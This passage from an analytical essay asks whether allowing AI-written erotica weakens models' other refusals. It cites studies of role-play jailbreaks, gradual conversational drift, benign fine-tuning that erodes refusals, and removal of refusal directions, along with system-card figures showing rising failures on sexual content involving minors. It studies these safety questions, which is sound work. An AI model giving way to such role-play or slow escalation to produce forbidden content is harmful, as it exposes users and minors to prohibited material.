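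Research from 2026 gives some reason to doubt that refusals hold up well in role-play. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, found that role-play can undo a model's refusal even when the model still internally represents the request as harmful. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) found that, in conversations about mental health, models tended to refuse an extreme request at the start but were more likely to give way late in a conversation that had built up slowly. Neither study examined drift from permitted to forbidden erotica, so they apply to an adult mode only by analogy.

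The most direct evidence comes from Common Sense Media's test of Good Rudi, a Grok companion that xAI offers to teenagers. In long conversations, Good Rudi began to reply in the voices of the adult companions, and testers could then get sexual content and erotic role-play meant only for adults. A service with no adult companions couldn't fail in exactly this way. But the test involved one product from a company with very few safety staff, and better engineering might have separated the teen and adult companions.

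No one seems to have compared the same model with and without permission to write erotica. Researchers could give both versions identical conversations that drift towards the same forbidden request and record how often each refuses it. The permissive version might refuse it less often, because the request differs only slightly from the several pages of explicit writing before it. It might also refuse it more often. Users who want a lawful explicit scene from a strict model have to lead it there gradually, and a model that learns to go along with them is learning to go along with gradual pressure in general. If adults can simply ask, the provider can train the model to be more suspicious of gradual pressure.

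Some safeguards also work before the conversation starts. Kieserman and colleagues argue that services where users design their own characters should have safeguards on how people create and describe those characters, as well as moderating conversations. A service could fix each character's age at creation and allow sexual role-play only with characters who are clearly adults. Staff could review the description once, but they can't review a scene in advance because the user and the model write it together.

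### Training

The most worrying possibility is that a model trained to write sex scenes would also become more willing to help with crimes. Developers teach models to refuse requests by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on examples of good answers. More fine-tuning for another purpose can partly undo that training. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 models that its researchers had fine-tuned on harmless data, as a provider might do for a business customer. In 84 of them (61%), compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

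If fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, fine-tuning on erotica presumably can too. But the finding also suggests that the risk isn't specific to erotica, because providers fine-tune their models for many reasons and have to repair the refusals each time. The models in the study were open ones, mostly small, and the researchers were not trying to preserve refusals as OpenAI would. A simple detector could still identify harmful requests from a model's internal activity, even after the model had stopped refusing them. A provider that monitors this activity, as Anthropic does with its probe, has some protection when refusals weaken.

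#### One refusal mechanism or several

Whether allowing sexual content makes a model more permissive on other subjects may depend on how it represents refusal. Models produce long lists of numbers as they process text, and researchers search these for "directions", patterns that go with a particular behaviour. If a single direction controls every refusal, training that weakens it to allow sexual content would also weaken refusals about weapons. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) summarises the debate. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues identified one direction that controlled refusals of harmful requests, but in 2025 Wollschläger and colleagues found several that worked independently.

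Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, help with crime and questions too incomplete to answer. Each kind had its own direction, and most pairs of directions scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet strengthening any of them had almost the same effect, making the model refuse more of everything, including harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or by asking for more information. Joad and colleagues also found that many kinds of refusal share a core of internal features, while other features are specific to one kind.

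When researchers removed the direction for safety refusals, refusals of several sorts of harmful request all fell sharply. The model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. Refusals on different safety topics therefore seem more closely linked to each other than to other kinds of refusal. This supports the worry that allowing sexual content would loosen other limits, but only by analogy. Removing a direction is a blunt intervention, and training on carefully chosen examples might change the features specific to sex without affecting those shared across safety topics.

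The effect may also depend on what triggers a model's refusals. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that refusals tracked whether a request was harmful in two of four models and tracked moral content more broadly in a third. The fourth was unclear. A model that refuses harmful requests could probably learn that a love scene between adults is harmless and still refuse to help make poison. The same training might loosen other limits in a model that refuses whatever seems morally charged. Nobody has tested this with erotica.

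Models appear to treat child abuse separately from sex. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which tested models that process both images and text, listed sexual content and child sexual exploitation as separate categories. Child sexual exploitation was one of two subjects that triggered the strongest refusals in nearly every model family. Refusals that start out strong may still work after weakening somewhat, but this result doesn't show that they would survive training on erotica.

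#### What OpenAI's own tests show

OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, come closer to direct evidence. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in December, the month for which Altman had promised erotica, disclosed that GPT-5.2 Instant refused fewer requests for sexual text. OpenAI treated this as a fault and added safeguards around the model to correct it. It said its testing suggested that the change did not affect other forbidden sexual content or content involving minors.

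Later results are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) compared four successive models on the same test. The table shows how often each one avoided producing forbidden content.

| Subject | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 93.2% | 94.0% | 85.7% | 80.6% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 92.4% | 90.8% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
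| Gore | 84.4% | 76.6% | 86.7% | 70.3% |
| Hate | 92.3% | 85.2% | 90.4% | 82.7% |
| Help with violent crime | 92.1% | 95.9% | 92.5% | 93.4% |
| Help with non-violent crime | 90.7% | 94.7% | 92.7% | 95.7% |

Failures rose from 6.8% to 19.4% for sexual content in general and from 7.6% to 19.0% for sexual content involving minors. Failures on requests for help with crime did not rise similarly. On this evidence, looser behaviour on sexual content may spread to content involving minors, the nearest and most serious sexual limit, without extending to requests for help with violence or fraud.

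OpenAI built the test from difficult conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and ran it without the other safeguards that surround the model, so these percentages are not failure rates in ChatGPT. OpenAI checked statistical significance only for the change from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant, and only the falls for sexual content and gore were significant. The latest fall for content involving minors could be due to chance, although the scores have dropped with each new model.

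The table also can't show that one fall caused the other. None of these models had an adult mode. A spokesperson said that GPT-5.3 Instant did not support adult content, according to VentureBeat's *GPT-5.3 Instant cuts hallucinations*. OpenAI had designed that model to give fewer needless warnings and dead ends, which might have weakened its refusals in both sexual categories. Scores for hate and gore also ended lower than they began, which fits a general loosening about offensive material better than one that began with sexual content.

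Results in other system cards are mixed. GPT-5.2 Instant scored 87.8% on a test that adds known jailbreaks to forbidden requests, down from its predecessor's 97.6%. OpenAI attributed part of the drop to grading errors and the rest to requests for help with illegal acts. The model that became freer with sexual text therefore also became easier to jailbreak on crime, as critics of adult modes would predict. But in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), the score for sexual content fell from 92.6% to 86.6% while the score for non-violent crime rose from 83.2% to 92.1%. This suggests that weaker refusals about sex don't reliably weaken refusals on other topics.

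The best evidence that allowing sexual content itself loosens other limits is still OpenAI's experience of building the adult mode, when models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality. This material was all sexual, and there is no comparable report of a model that was trained to write sex scenes and then began giving other kinds of prohibited help, such as instructions for making a weapon.

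A model can learn to distinguish permitted from prohibited sexual content if its developer trains it on examples of both. Training only on permitted scenes teaches a model to comply, but adding pairs of similar requests, one between adults and one with a character who might be 16, would teach it which detail makes a request unacceptable. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones. That result covers requests in general, not erotica specifically, so it shows only that a model can become more permissive without becoming less careful.

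A direct test would be simple to design. A developer could take two copies of one model, train one to write lawful erotica, give both the same amount of training overall, and compare their refusals on every other subject. OpenAI may have run something like this while building the mode, but it hasn't published any results.

### Pressure from rivals and users

Erotica attracts users, so a company that permits it may push others to follow. Gruber (2026), a technology blogger, quotes a June report by The Information in which two recent xAI employees estimated that pornographic pictures and videos and adult role-play accounted for well over half of Grok's traffic. If the estimate is even roughly right, rivals know how much use they are turning away. Lai worries about a "race to the bottom" in which companies relax their standards to win customers.

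xAI itself appears to have responded to this kind of pressure. The Independent, summarising the Washington Post's investigation, reported that Musk pushed for more sexual output to revive Grok's popularity. The larger companies then moved the other way. Axios described them as retreating from adult content after the Grok scandal, even though demand was growing. OpenAI had both a rival to match and users asking for the feature, and it still gave up its plan. So competition encourages permission, but scandal, investors and regulators can outweigh it.

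It is less clear that competition over erotica would loosen other limits. Grok's rules are also lenient about other subjects. They allow hypothetical stories about chemical warfare, for example, and apply the test of clear intent to crime and weapons as well as sex. In its June safety framework, xAI (2026) still called training models to decline requests "showing clear intent" its most basic safeguard against malicious use. But this leniency probably reflects one company's general attitude. Nothing suggests that xAI relaxed its rules on weapons because it had first allowed erotica.

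US law also limits how far companies could go in competing over explicit images. Pfefferkorn explained to Hendrix that Section 230, which shields online services from many claims over what users post, does not protect companies that break federal criminal law on child abuse images. Companies can compete to offer more explicit pictures of invented adults, but they could be prosecuted if they compete by being lenient about images of children. She thought the legal risk was less clear for text, which is what OpenAI had planned to allow.

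Lai suggests that people may learn that limits are negotiable when a chatbot claims to have limits and then ignores them. Users who see a provider drop its ban on erotica might likewise expect it to drop another ban if enough people complain. But Kieserman and colleagues warn that if the main services heavily restrict intimate role-play, users who want it may move to less regulated ones, where they may find fewer limits of any kind.

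A provider that explains why it permits one thing and forbids another is less likely to teach users that every rule is temporary. It could say, for example, that adults may read sex scenes but nobody may have sexual material about children or real people who haven't agreed to it. That reason will still apply next year. OpenAI's original ban grouped erotica with slurs and gore as unsuitable for work, and a user who found that reason silly had little cause to respect the other rules on the list.
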